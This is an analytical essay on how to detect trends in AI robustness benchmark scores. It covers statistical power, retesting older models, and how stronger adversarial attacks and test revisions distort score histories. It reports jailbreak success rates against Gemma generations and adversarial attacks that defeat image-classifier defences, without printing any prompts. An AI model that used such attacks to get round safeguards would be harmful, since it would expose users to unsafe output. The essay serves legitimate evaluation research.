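Models are also not independent. A developer often trains its next model on similar data with similar safety methods, so if one model resists attacks unusually well, its successor probably will too. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) gives a way to estimate the effect of this dependence. In a long series, L scores carry about as much information about a trend as L × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones, where φ is the correlation between consecutive scores. When φ is 0.5, this is a third of the actual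 number. In the example with 12 models a year, 24 models over two years would count as only eight independent ones, so detecting a trend takes as long as it would with four independent models a year.

A score history usually mixes several developers, and autocorrelation describes only the dependence between neighbouring scores, not the differences between developers. Suppose the first four models come from a developer that does little safety training and the last four from one that does a lot. The scores will rise even if neither developer has improved. An analyst can guard against this by fitting a separate level for each developer, though this uses up some of the few degrees of freedom available, or by checking whether the trend also appears within each developer's own models.

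Estimating φ is also hard. Weatherhead and colleagues note that a few years of monthly data are enough to estimate the scatter fairly well, but that φ takes much longer. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years. If researchers had estimated φ from only two years of monthly data, the 95% range around that answer would run from 9 to 20 years. With five years of data, it would still run from about 11 to 17. A benchmark with eight scores provides far less data, so it makes more sense to try several values of φ than to trust a single estimate.

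The frontier series has a more basic problem, which is that it can never fall. It rises even when models are not improving, because each new model is another chance to set a record by luck. Suppose eight models come out at four a year, the scatter is 5 points and there is no trend. On average, the best score after eight models will be about 7 points higher than the first model's score. A straight line through the average frontier series rises by about 3.6 points a year, which is steeper than the slowest real trend in the table.

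Ordinary regression tests do not apply to a frontier series, because they treat each point as new information, while the series repeats the old record whenever a new model fails to beat it. Florida's statisticians found a related problem with multi-year averages, in which neighbouring values share much of the same data. In their 1,000 simulations with random numbers, regressions on the multi-year rates produced significant trends almost 30% of the time, whereas a test at their 95% level should do so about 5% of the time. Their simulations did not involve frontier series, so the 30% figure does not apply to them, but the cause is similar. An analyst who wants the underlying trend should fit a line to all the comparable scores. To test whether the frontier itself has risen faster than luck would explain, one could simulate many sets of models that do not improve and compare their frontier series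 with the real one.

The formula applies to a straight-line trend with constant scatter on an unchanged test. A level shift or a bend in the trend would need more data or a different model.

### Minimum lengths in other fields

Researchers in other fields have also worked out how long their records must be. The most useful comparison is with wildlife counts. In *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, White (2019) worked out the length from real records instead of a formula.

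White began with a database of 2,444 animal population records and kept the 822 that covered at least 35 years without gaps. These came from 477 vertebrate species. Of the 822 records, 747 were for birds, 66 for bony fish, seven for mammals and two for sharks.

White then asked how often a shorter study of the same population would have found a trend. A 35-year record, for example, contains 26 stretches of ten consecutive years. White fitted a straight line to each stretch and tested whether its slope differed significantly from zero. The share of stretches with a significant slope was the statistical power at that length, meaning the chance of detecting a trend. The minimum time for a population was the shortest length at which this share reached 80%.

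The populations needed 15.9 years of data on average, with a standard deviation of 8.3 years. About 72% needed at least 10 years, and 30.7% needed at least 20. Fish typically needed more than 20 years, while most birds needed fewer.

The data did not support White's expectation that long-lived species would need longer records. The strength of the trend, the variability of the population and its autocorrelation accounted for 75.1% of the explained differences in minimum time. Five biological traits, including generation length and body mass, accounted for only 5.99% in the bird populations with trait data. None of these traits was a significant predictor once White allowed for the other three factors.

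The International Union for Conservation of Nature can list a species as vulnerable if its population has fallen by 30% over ten years or three generations. White checked this rule against 162 populations that had declined by at least 30% over ten years. For many of them the rule required more years of data than were statistically necessary, and for others it required too few. White concludes that a single threshold is unwise and that each monitoring programme needs its own calculation. Requiring every benchmark to run for two years would have the same weakness.

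White found that populations with strong autocorrelation needed fewer years, which seems to contradict Weatherhead and colleagues' finding that autocorrelation lengthens the wait. The two may be measuring different kinds of autocorrelation. Weatherhead and colleagues' φ measures the autocorrelation that remains after removing the trend, while White reports autocorrelation in population size, which a strong trend can itself produce. For example, if a population falls steadily, each year's count will be close to the last. Ordinary regression also finds false trends more easily when successive values are alike, so some of White's minimum times may be too short.

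The study has other limits. White treated each long record as representative of its population, and the overlapping stretches are not independent. White also used a power threshold of 80%, lower than Weatherhead and colleagues' 90%. Using 80% in the benchmark formula would replace 3.3 with about 2.8 and shorten every wait by about a tenth.

Climate researchers have found similarly long minimums. Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011), in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, studied 32 years of satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere. In one version of the data, ten-year trends ranged from a cooling of 0.05°C a decade to a warming of 0.44°C, depending on the starting date. Every 20-year trend showed warming, between 0.15°C and 0.25°C a decade. Santer and colleagues concluded that identifying human effects on the average temperature of this layer requires at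 least 17 years of data.

The minimum can vary widely even within one field. Henson, Beaulieu and Lampitt (2016), in *Observing climate change trends in ocean biogeochemistry*, applied Weatherhead and colleagues' formula to simulations of eight ocean properties. Acidity needed 13.9 years of data, because its trend is strong and its natural variation small. Primary production, the growth of plankton and other photosynthetic organisms, needed 32.3 years. These figures may be too low, because Henson and colleagues used yearly values and the formula they print doesn't correct for having one value a year instead of 12. If they made no such correction, the adapted formula suggests the true times needed are about 2.3 times as long.

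Benchmark designers can use the reasoning behind these numbers, but not the numbers themselves. Seventeen years is the answer for a layer of air that warms by a fraction of a degree each decade, and AI models change much faster. In any field, dividing the scatter by the yearly trend gives the time the trend takes to move the measurements by one standard deviation. In Weatherhead and colleagues' example, with 10% variation and a trend of 5% a decade, that time is 20 years. For a benchmark with a scatter of 5 points and a trend of 10 points a year, it is six months, and if the trend slows to 3 points a year, it becomes 20 months.

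## Testing older models to build a history

The calculations above depend on when models came out, so a laboratory that publishes a robustness benchmark this month can build a history without waiting years, by running the benchmark on existing models from 2023, 2024 and 2025. This is called retrospective testing. In the earlier example of a trend of 10 points a year, the laboratory needed eight or nine models released over about two years. Collecting those scores from existing models may take a few weeks.

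The evaluator first writes down a rule for choosing models by release date, such as each developer's leading model in every half-year, and then finds the exact version of each model. A hosted model, which users reach through the developer's servers, may have both a general name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, and a dated name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. The evaluator needs the dated name because the developer can switch the general name to a newer version. The evaluator then runs every model with the same harness, attacks and judge, and plots each score against the model's release date.

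One harness and one judge produce all the scores, so a change in either can't cause a level shift partway through the history. But the old models must still be available, and the test must be fair to models of very different ages.

### METR's six-year series

The best-known history of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

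METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The HCAST collection supplied 97, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven are eight-hour research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. The remaining 66 are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR timed more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, though METR had to estimate 21 of the lengths.

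Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is 50%, a model has a 50% chance of success on a task as long as its horizon. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, its chance is 20% on a task four times as long and 80% on a task a quarter as long.

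The series covers 12 frontier models, the most capable of their time, released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, has a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. A frontier series tends to rise by luck alone, but luck could not plausibly explain a rise this large. Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope than in any single horizon, because the models share much of the error from the choice of tasks.

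All three models from before 2023 needed special treatment. GPT-2 could not process enough text at once to work with the harness, so METR gave it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, reasoning that a far more capable model had also scored zero. Removing these assumed scores made almost no difference. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates. As a check, METR fitted a trend to the models from 2023 onwards without the short tasks. It broadly agreed with the full series, although growth was about 20% faster.

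### Robustness across model generations

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, applied the same approach to robustness by testing four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mitra ran an automated search three times per model to develop jailbreaks, starting from the same pool of 400 harmful requests, and one AI judge scored all the answers. The table gives the average share of attacks that drew a harmful answer and the share that the model did not refuse, whether or not the answer was harmful.

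| Model | Release year | Size (billion parameters) | Harmful answers (%) | Not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2024 | 7 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 9 | 19.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 12 | 33.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | 31 | 12.3 | 33.9 |

The newest model did best, but the history does not establish a trend. With the generations treated as evenly spaced, the best-fitting line through the harmful-answer rates falls by 1.2 points per generation, with a standard error of 4.8. All three runs on Gemma 3 gave higher rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with only three runs per model, two models would separate this completely by chance one time in ten, and Mitra does not claim statistical significance. Each generation was also larger than the one before, so the comparison can't separate the effect of newer training from the effect of size.

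*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) is a broader study that has since been extended to newer models. It covers 33 versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. One part used simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The researchers used other language models to prepare altered instructions and questions in advance, then gave these to the versions they were comparing.

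The tests showed no consistent improvement from version to version. In one, GPT-4 had to judge how two sentences were logically related after seeing a few examples. With altered instructions, the four versions released between June 2023 and April 2024 scored 87.7%, 82.7%, 85.0% and 65.2%. Accuracy with the original instructions also fell, from 87.1% for the first version to 68.5% for the last. Most of the decline was therefore because the model got worse at the task in general, and only a small part was because it became more sensitive to the alterations.

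Comparing versions within one family removes differences between developers, but it leaves few models. If the scatter were 5 points, a trend across these four GPT-4 versions would have to be at least about 27 points a year, given their release dates, to have a 90% chance of being detected. The results show that a new version can be worse than the last, but they are too few to rule out slow improvement over several years.

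### Models that evaluators can no longer run

METR ran into the problem of missing models again when it expanded its task set in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. METR did run the new tasks on o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 before they were withdrawn.

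Some models were never available to outsiders. Epoch AI reports its own results only for models it can run, which excludes internal models such as PaLM and Gopher.

The model behind a name can also change. Liu and colleagues ran their classification tests every week from late January 2024. In mid-February, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell on three of the five tasks and rose on another. According to OpenAI's release notes, the name gpt-3.5-turbo had switched from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version on 16 February. An evaluator who recorded only the general name would have attributed the new model's scores to the old one.

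Open weights solve much of this problem, because an evaluator can keep a copy of the model. This has long made retrospective testing easier for image classifiers. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) tested models ranging from early neural networks to recent foundation models on four benchmarks, using one framework. Testing language models takes more care, because many evaluators run open-weight models through hosting companies. Epoch AI found that the same open-weight model's scores varied by host, and that some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones. Mitra avoided this by running all four Gemma models on one machine with the same software.

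Substituting one model for another is riskier when measuring robustness than when measuring general ability. METR chose stand-ins that OpenAI advertised as performing equally well, but models that perform equally well on ordinary tasks can respond differently to attacks. Even successive versions of one model can differ in robustness. Liu and colleagues found that, of the three versions of GPT-3.5 they tested, the November 2023 version was the best at resisting jailbreaks and the worst at classifying altered text.

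Developers could help by preserving retired models and letting outside evaluators run them. For a hosted chatbot, they would also need to preserve any separate safety filters, because the filters affect whether an attack succeeds. Until such access is common, the safest course is to run new tests on a model before its developer withdraws it, as METR does.

### Old models at the bottom of the scale

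An old model may still run but score so low that the result is hardly informative. For example, Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, where random guessing gives 25%. Models near that level could differ a good deal in ability and still score almost the same. A history that includes them would look flat for a few years and then turn upwards, which a reader could mistake for acceleration.

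METR added 66 short tasks to tell its oldest models apart. The GPT-3 substitute failed every longer task, so without the short ones GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both have scored zero. Adding them created a smaller problem, because the two groups of tasks were timed differently. The times for the short tasks came from METR's own staff, while most of those for the longer tasks came from outside contractors and included reading the instructions. Models' success rates jump between the two groups. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but with a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes falls in that range, so the shape of the series around 2023 is less certain than the overall rise.

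Robustness benchmarks can include a similar range of difficulty. On ImageNet-C, for example, a weak classifier can still do better than guessing when the images are only mildly corrupted.

Jailbreak tests can also make a weak model look safe when its answers are just useless. Gemma 1 failed to refuse 59.4% of the attacks, but the judge found harmful content in only 21.3% of its answers. Mitra suggests that attacks on Gemma 3 may have succeeded more often partly because it is more capable. Reporting both rates, as Mitra does, helps readers see whether a low score comes from refusals or from poor answers.

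### Prompts and harnesses that suit some models better

Models also lose points for reasons unrelated to the property being tested. Epoch AI recorded scores of 13% to 15% for three models on GPQA Diamond because they had not given their answers in the required format. Each question has four options, so guessing would be expected to score 25%. Newer models can have the same problem. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 classified 87.4% of unaltered film reviews correctly, but the November version classified only 18.9% correctly. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the later version often didn't follow the answer template.

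The effect can be larger for agents. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that weaker models are especially sensitive. When METR changed its software, the estimated horizon of an older model, GPT-4o, fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 on the same tasks. If an evaluator designs a harness around this year's models, older ones may score below their real ability, which makes the trend too steep.

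One remedy is to adapt the prompt to each model, using practice tasks that don't count towards the score. METR gave o1 and o1-preview different scaffolds because these models had trouble using tools. But too much adaptation can turn into tuning for the test and makes scores harder to compare. Evaluators could reasonably publish one set of scores from a common harness and another from adapted ones, and count formatting failures separately. If the trend appears only in the common-harness scores, the harness may be causing it.

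### What newer models have already seen

A new model may have trained on material that resembles the test, while an older one could not have. This has happened with ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. Classifiers then typically learned from a curated set of clean photographs, so blur and heavy compression were unfamiliar. Many later models learned from huge collections of images from the web, and *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same kinds of damage are easy to find there. A rise in ImageNet-C scores since 2019 could mean that models handle unfamiliar images better, or that they have seen many more blurred images in training.

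How a model learned matters a great deal if its score is meant to predict performance under conditions that nobody has tested, though not to someone who only needs it to classify blurred photographs. Li and colleagues therefore created six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures. They tested 58 models, from older designs such as ResNet to recent ones trained on web images. Scores on a matching version of ImageNet-C had levelled off, while the new distortions still produced large differences. The new distortions may lose this advantage if future training sets include similar images.

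Developers also train models to resist known attacks. The newest GPT-4o version in Liu and colleagues' study generally resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors, but it did no better on altered classification tasks. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had worked on jailbreaks because they were a prominent concern in 2024. Training against known attacks is a legitimate defence, and it does make models more resistant to them. To find out whether the improvement extends to other attacks, an evaluator needs attacks that neither the old nor the new models have encountered, and must keep them private.

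Benchmark tasks are often only partly secret. METR withholds the contents of most of its tasks, but descriptions of them are public. The essay *How to game the METR plot* notes that a developer could use these descriptions to create similar training exercises. It does not accuse developers of doing this to improve their results. Many of the tasks involve cybersecurity or machine learning, which companies have commercial reasons to train for anyway. Either kind of training could help newer models in a way that it could not have helped GPT-2.

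A test can also be biased against new models. Kwa and colleagues note that designers often select questions because current models get them wrong, which lowers those models' scores more than other models' scores. Attacks can introduce the same bias. In Mitra's study, attacks developed against one Gemma generation drew harmful answers from that generation 12.3% to 33.7% of the time, but from the others only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. If a laboratory developed all its attacks against a 2026 model and then ran them on older models, the 2026 model could look like the most vulnerable in the series. METR avoided selection bias in its short tasks by writing them before running any model on them. It then removed five of the original 71 because more than one person had failed them.

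### Deciding which old models to include

Even if every test is fair, the choice of models can create a trend. In the Gemma results, the harmful-answer rate rises by 6.2 points per generation over the first three generations but falls by about 21 points between the last two. Someone who chose the models after seeing the scores could make the rate appear to rise or fall.

Practical limits also affect which models are tested. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. Including only models known for good security would be a mistake for a robustness benchmark, since the aim is to find out whether security has improved.

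Like a change of developers, model availability can create a false trend. Suppose the share of attacks resisted is 15 percentage points higher for hosted models than for open-weight ones, and neither group is improving. An evaluator tests four open-weight models from 2024, because the hosted models from that year are no longer available, and four hosted models from 2026. The later group will score 15 points higher, and the chart will show a rise of about 7.5 points a year.

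The best protection against biased selection is to set the rule for choosing models before testing and to publish every result. For example, the evaluator could select the most widely used model from each of five developers as of every January and July, and leave a gap when a model is no longer available. If the series has to mix open-weight and hosted models, every period should include both.

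## How stronger attacks change what old scores mean

A laboratory that can still run all the old models must also decide which attacks to run on them. Attackers keep finding new techniques, so a test that was demanding in 2023 may be weak by 2026 standards. When evaluators switch to a stronger attack, scores fall even though the models are the same. Image-classifier researchers have faced this problem since at least 2018, and their records show how much it can distort a score history.

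### Why a measured score is an upper bound

A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly after every change an attacker is permitted to make. The changes must be limited because an attacker who could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog would always succeed. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual rule lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers chose this limit so that the object in the photograph should stay the same.

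Evaluators cannot check every permitted change to an image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 values within the limit, so the number of permitted versions of one photograph has nearly 3,800 digits. Evaluators instead run attacks that search for a version the classifier gets wrong. If an attack finds none, they credit the classifier, even though the attack may have missed one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats a measured score as an upper bound on robust accuracy. How close the score is to the true value depends on the quality of the attack.

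Suppose a classifier is truly robust on 50 of 100 photographs. An attack that finds errors on 30 of the other 50 gives it a score of 70%. If a better attack finds errors on 45 of those 50 two years later, the score drops to 55%. Adding an attack can never raise a score of this kind, because the classifier has to withstand every attack.

Many language-model benchmarks instead report the average share of attacks that a model resists. That average can rise or fall when the attacks change, and it makes models look more robust. If a model resists each of ten attacks 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it resists all ten on only about 35% of requests.

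For some classifiers, researchers can also prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, lists one classifier from 2020 with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured score of 32.64%, so no future attack within the same limit can lower that score by more than 0.4 points. But this classifier correctly classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs, and others from the same year have measured scores above 60%. Croce and colleagues note that provable bounds often fall far below a model's real robustness, so they rank classifiers by measured scores.

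### A ten-point drop halfway through a record

In a hypothetical series of eight models, each is 2 points more robust than the last. After the fourth, the evaluators adopt a stronger attack that lowers every model's score by 10 points.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score when first tested | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Score with the new attack throughout | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 |

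The best-fitting line through the first row of scores rises by about 0.1 points per model instead of 2. A reader would conclude that progress had stopped and estimate a scatter of about 2.8 points where there is none. Retesting the first four models under the new attack gives the second row, where the slope is 2 again.

Subtracting 10 points from the old scores would work just as well here only because the example assumes every model loses the same amount. Real classifiers have lost very different amounts, so an evaluator who doesn't retest cannot know how much to subtract.

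Environmental records have similar breaks when a station replaces an instrument or moves to a new site. Weatherhead and colleagues give an approximation for the error in the slope if an analyst ignores the break and successive measurements are independent:

error in slope ≈ 6 × shift × τ × (1 − τ) ÷ n

Here τ (tau) is the fraction of the record before the shift, and n is the number of models in the record. With a shift of −10 points halfway through a record of eight models, the error is about −1.9 points per model, which cancels nearly all of the true slope. Doubling the record to 16 models, with the shift still in the middle, only halves the error.

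If retesting is impossible, the analyst can estimate the shift together with the trend, in effect by fitting two parallel lines. In the invented example this gives the correct slope, because both halves rise by 2 points per model. With real scatter it costs a lot of precision. The early and late models are the most informative about a slope, and the analyst can no longer compare them directly. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that a shift halfway through a record doubles the standard error of the slope. The time needed to detect a trend grows by roughly this factor:

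1 ÷ [1 − 3τ(1 − τ)]^(1/3)

A shift in the middle of the record multiplies the years of data needed by 1.59, and a shift a quarter or three quarters of the way through multiplies them by 1.32. In the paper's ultraviolet radiation example, detecting the trend takes 11.9 years of data without a shift, 15.7 years with an early or late one, and 18.9 years with one in the middle. For the robustness benchmark in the earlier calculation, with a trend of 10 points a year, a scatter of 5 points and four models a year, a shift in the middle would extend the wait from 2.0 years to 3.2.

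Weatherhead and colleagues consider a single shift, but a benchmark may change its attacks every year. If nobody retests the old models, only models from the same year can be compared. Extending the adapted formula to this case raises the wait from two years to more than eight. Such a benchmark would probably never accumulate a usable history.

Overlapping measurements reduce the uncertainty that a change of instrument adds. In one of Weatherhead and colleagues' cases, a shift of unknown size makes the standard error 1.8 times as large as in an unbroken record, but good comparison measurements from both instruments reduce this to 1.2 times. Benchmark maintainers can similarly run the old and new attacks on some of the same models, which lets them link the two versions statistically.

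These calculations assume a sudden change. Weatherhead and colleagues warn that their model doesn't suit an instrument that drifts, and a team of human attackers who become a little more skilled every month would be such an instrument. If their growing skill lowers scores by 3 points a year while better models raise them by 3, the scores will stay flat. More data of the same kind would not separate the two effects, so the team would need to attack some of the old models again.

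### How re-evaluation changed image classifiers' scores

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defences whose creators claimed they would withstand even an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and left out those with mathematical proofs. They kept to the limits each defence's creators had set on how much an attacker could change an input, so the new results tested the original claims.

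Seven of the nine defences relied on making errors hard for the usual attack software to find, without removing them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Under their attacks, four of these defences had an accuracy of 0%, and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images, and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%. The nine results come from different collections of images and different limits, so they can't be ranked against each other. But a score history assembled from the papers' own claims would have shown several defences as major advances when they offered almost no protection.

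Each of these re-evaluations took expert work on a particular defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that anyone could run in the same way, without adjusting it for each new model. Researchers testing their own defences had often chosen unsuitable settings, which made the attacks too weak.

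Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. All but two scored lower than their creators had reported, and 13 scored lower by more than 10%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, but do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

Some classifiers lost much more accuracy than others. A classifier from a 2020 paper had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50% and a further attack by Croce and colleagues reduced to 7.40%. The best-known adversarially trained classifier lost much less. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47% in 2018, and AutoAttack gives 44.04% under almost the same limit. On that classifier, Croce and colleagues found a difference of only 0.03 points between the two most effective attacks on record. Such close agreement suggests that the upper bound is close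 to the true robust accuracy, although Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks have become specialised to the few classifiers that everyone tests.

### RobustBench's record by year

*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench's maintainers normally run AutoAttack on each classifier themselves instead of relying on its creators' figures. They exclude three kinds of defence that a standard test can't assess reliably.

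RobustBench also accounts for later attacks by giving each entry two scores. One comes from AutoAttack, and the other, labelled "best known", is the lowest score from AutoAttack or any other recorded evaluation. The leaderboard ranks entries by their best known score. AutoAttack issues a warning when its results suggest that it has missed errors, and the maintainers encourage researchers to follow up with attacks adapted to the classifier being tested.

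Croce and colleagues plan to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack proves consistently stronger with a similar amount of computation. The switch would cause a level shift in the scores, but they should be able to correct it by retesting earlier models. They ask for a copy of each new classifier, and their public collection already held more than 80 models when they described it.

The record on CIFAR-10 was 73.71% in April 2026. The table shows the best score by the end of each year, based on the conference or preprint dates on the leaderboard. The last column shows what the record would have been if the leaderboard had used only AutoAttack.

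| Year | Record, best known score (%) | Record, AutoAttack only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | 59.53 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | 65.87 | 65.88 |
| 2021 | 66.56 | 71.28 |
| 2022 | 66.56 | 71.28 |
| 2023 | 71.07 | 71.28 |
| 2024 | 73.71 | 75.28 |
| 2025 | 73.71 | 75.28 |

The figures for 2018 and 2019 are retrospective, since AutoAttack came out in 2020. Both columns rise by about 30 points over the whole period, so the choice between them mainly affects when the record appears to have risen. The best known scores show progress nearly stopping in 2021 and 2022 and resuming in 2023, while the scores from AutoAttack alone show a jump in 2021 and then no change for two years. Most of this difference comes from one 2021 classifier, which scored 71.28% against AutoAttack but 64.20% against a more suitable attack.

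The record stayed flat in 2025 simply because RobustBench had no new entries. Its April 2026 leaderboard lists 98 robust classifiers, none from 2025 or 2026. The flat stretch is therefore little evidence of whether classifiers could have improved.

Progress may have become harder for other reasons too. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some leading methods exactly. The current record comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which reports that people also fail to recognise many of the attacked images that its best classifier got wrong. The permitted changes evidently sometimes make the object unrecognisable, so a perfect score may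 be impossible.

Later attacks have also reversed some apparent improvements. In four cases, researchers added a new component to a classifier already on a RobustBench leaderboard. The last case in the table comes from RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Images and date of the addition | Original classifier, best known (%) | With the addition, AutoAttack (%) | With the addition, best known (%) |
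|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2021 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| CIFAR-10, June 2024 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-10, June 2024 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100, June 2024 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

On AutoAttack, every addition seemed to help, by 1 to 5 points. After further attacks, every modified classifier scored below the original. This removes the evidence that the additions helped, but it doesn't prove that they did harm. The originals may not have been attacked as hard, and each score is only an upper bound on true robustness, so a lower score doesn't prove lower robustness. The record has also typically changed by 1 to 5 points a year since 2020, so errors of this size can easily change the apparent pace of progress.

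Best known scores may make progress look larger than it is, because researchers have had less time to attack the newest models. As a rough check, I compared a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from around the end of 2020 with the scores in April 2026. Of the 44 robust classifiers in the older copy, 42 had exactly the same score, one had gained 0.03 points, and the other was the classifier that fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The bias therefore seems small for typical classifiers, although a score can also stay the same because nobody has tried to lower it. Scores for recent classifiers with unusual components deserve more caution.

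### Frozen and updated attack sets

Research on language models in 2025 and 2026 generally found that defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks did much worse once testers adapted the attacks to each defence. Designers of robustness benchmarks must therefore decide whether to keep their attacks fixed or improve them over time.

With a frozen attack set, the evaluator runs the same attacks on every model for as long as the benchmark lasts. Scores from 2026 and 2029 are then comparable, provided the harness and scoring rule also stay the same, and each new model needs only one round of testing. But developers train their models to resist known attacks, so rising scores may show only better resistance to the attacks of 2026.

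AutoAttack is less vulnerable to this than a list of prompts because, although its procedure is fixed, it searches for new errors in each classifier. A language-model benchmark that sends every model the same 500 prompts doesn't search for new errors, so its results will probably lose their meaning sooner. But the four modified classifiers show that even a fixed procedure can be misleading.

With an updated set, the evaluator adds stronger attacks as they appear. This keeps the scores closer to what a capable attacker could achieve today, but scores from before and after an update are not comparable unless the evaluator retests the old models, which is possible only while those models are still available. Retesting soon becomes most of the work. Suppose a laboratory tests four models a year for five years and updates its attacks at the end of each of the first four years. A frozen set requires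 20 tests. The updated set requires the same 20, plus 4, 8, 12 and 16 repeat tests after the four updates, for a total of 60.

The strongest reason to run both series is that together they can show what kind of progress models have made, which the frozen series can't show alone. In the invented example, the frozen series would have risen from 60 to 74, while the retested series rises from 50 to 64. Both gain 2 points per model, so the improvement extends to an attack that the early models' developers had never seen. If the retested series had stayed at 50 while the frozen one still rose to 74, the most likely explanation would be that developers had trained their models against the old attacks.

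RobustBench takes a similar approach, treating AutoAttack and adapted attacks as complementary. Adapted attacks alone would be a poor basis for a score history because they depend on volunteers. Croce and colleagues describe an earlier site, RobustML, that collected outside re-evaluations but did not run a standard attack on every defence. It received too few submissions and no longer gives a full picture of the field. A fixed test gives every model at least one comparable score, even if nobody writes an adapted attack for it.

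Adapted attacks need some standardization before their results can support a trend. An expert who spends a month on one model will probably find more weaknesses than one who spends a day on another, and the difference could look like a change in robustness. An evaluator can limit this effect by allowing the same number of attempts and hours of expert work for each model, including the old ones, and by publishing the attack set's version with every score.

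## Linking scores across versions and benchmarks

Like stronger attacks, new questions, harness updates and new judges can make a benchmark's later scores incomparable with its earlier ones. Maintainers usually have good reasons for these changes. They may have found faulty questions, or the leading models may now score too close together for the test to separate them. Small technical changes can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported that its model's τ-bench score differed by 23 percentage points depending on which interface carried the requests.

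An analyst can sometimes repair the break by working out how scores on the old test correspond to scores on the new one. This is called linking, and it only works if enough models have been tested on both.

### The Vectara hallucination leaderboard

Vectara's leaderboard measures how often models hallucinate, or add unsupported claims, when they summarise an article. It tests factual accuracy rather than robustness, but it provides a clear recent example of a revision that broke a series of scores. A judge model called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

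Stanford's AI Index reports hallucination rates for 15 top models each year. The rates ranged from 1.3% to 2.9% in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) and from 1.8% to 5.4% in the next edition, so the best models seem to have become much worse. Stanford HAI notes that the newer results "reflect a different set of models", but does not mention a change in the test.

Vectara had replaced the test's 1,000 short articles with more than 7,700, including much longer ones, and rewritten the prompt. About half of the new articles are complex texts, such as technical manuals. Vectara wanted a harder test because models had clustered at the top of the old one, and it reported that the new rates were "much higher than before".

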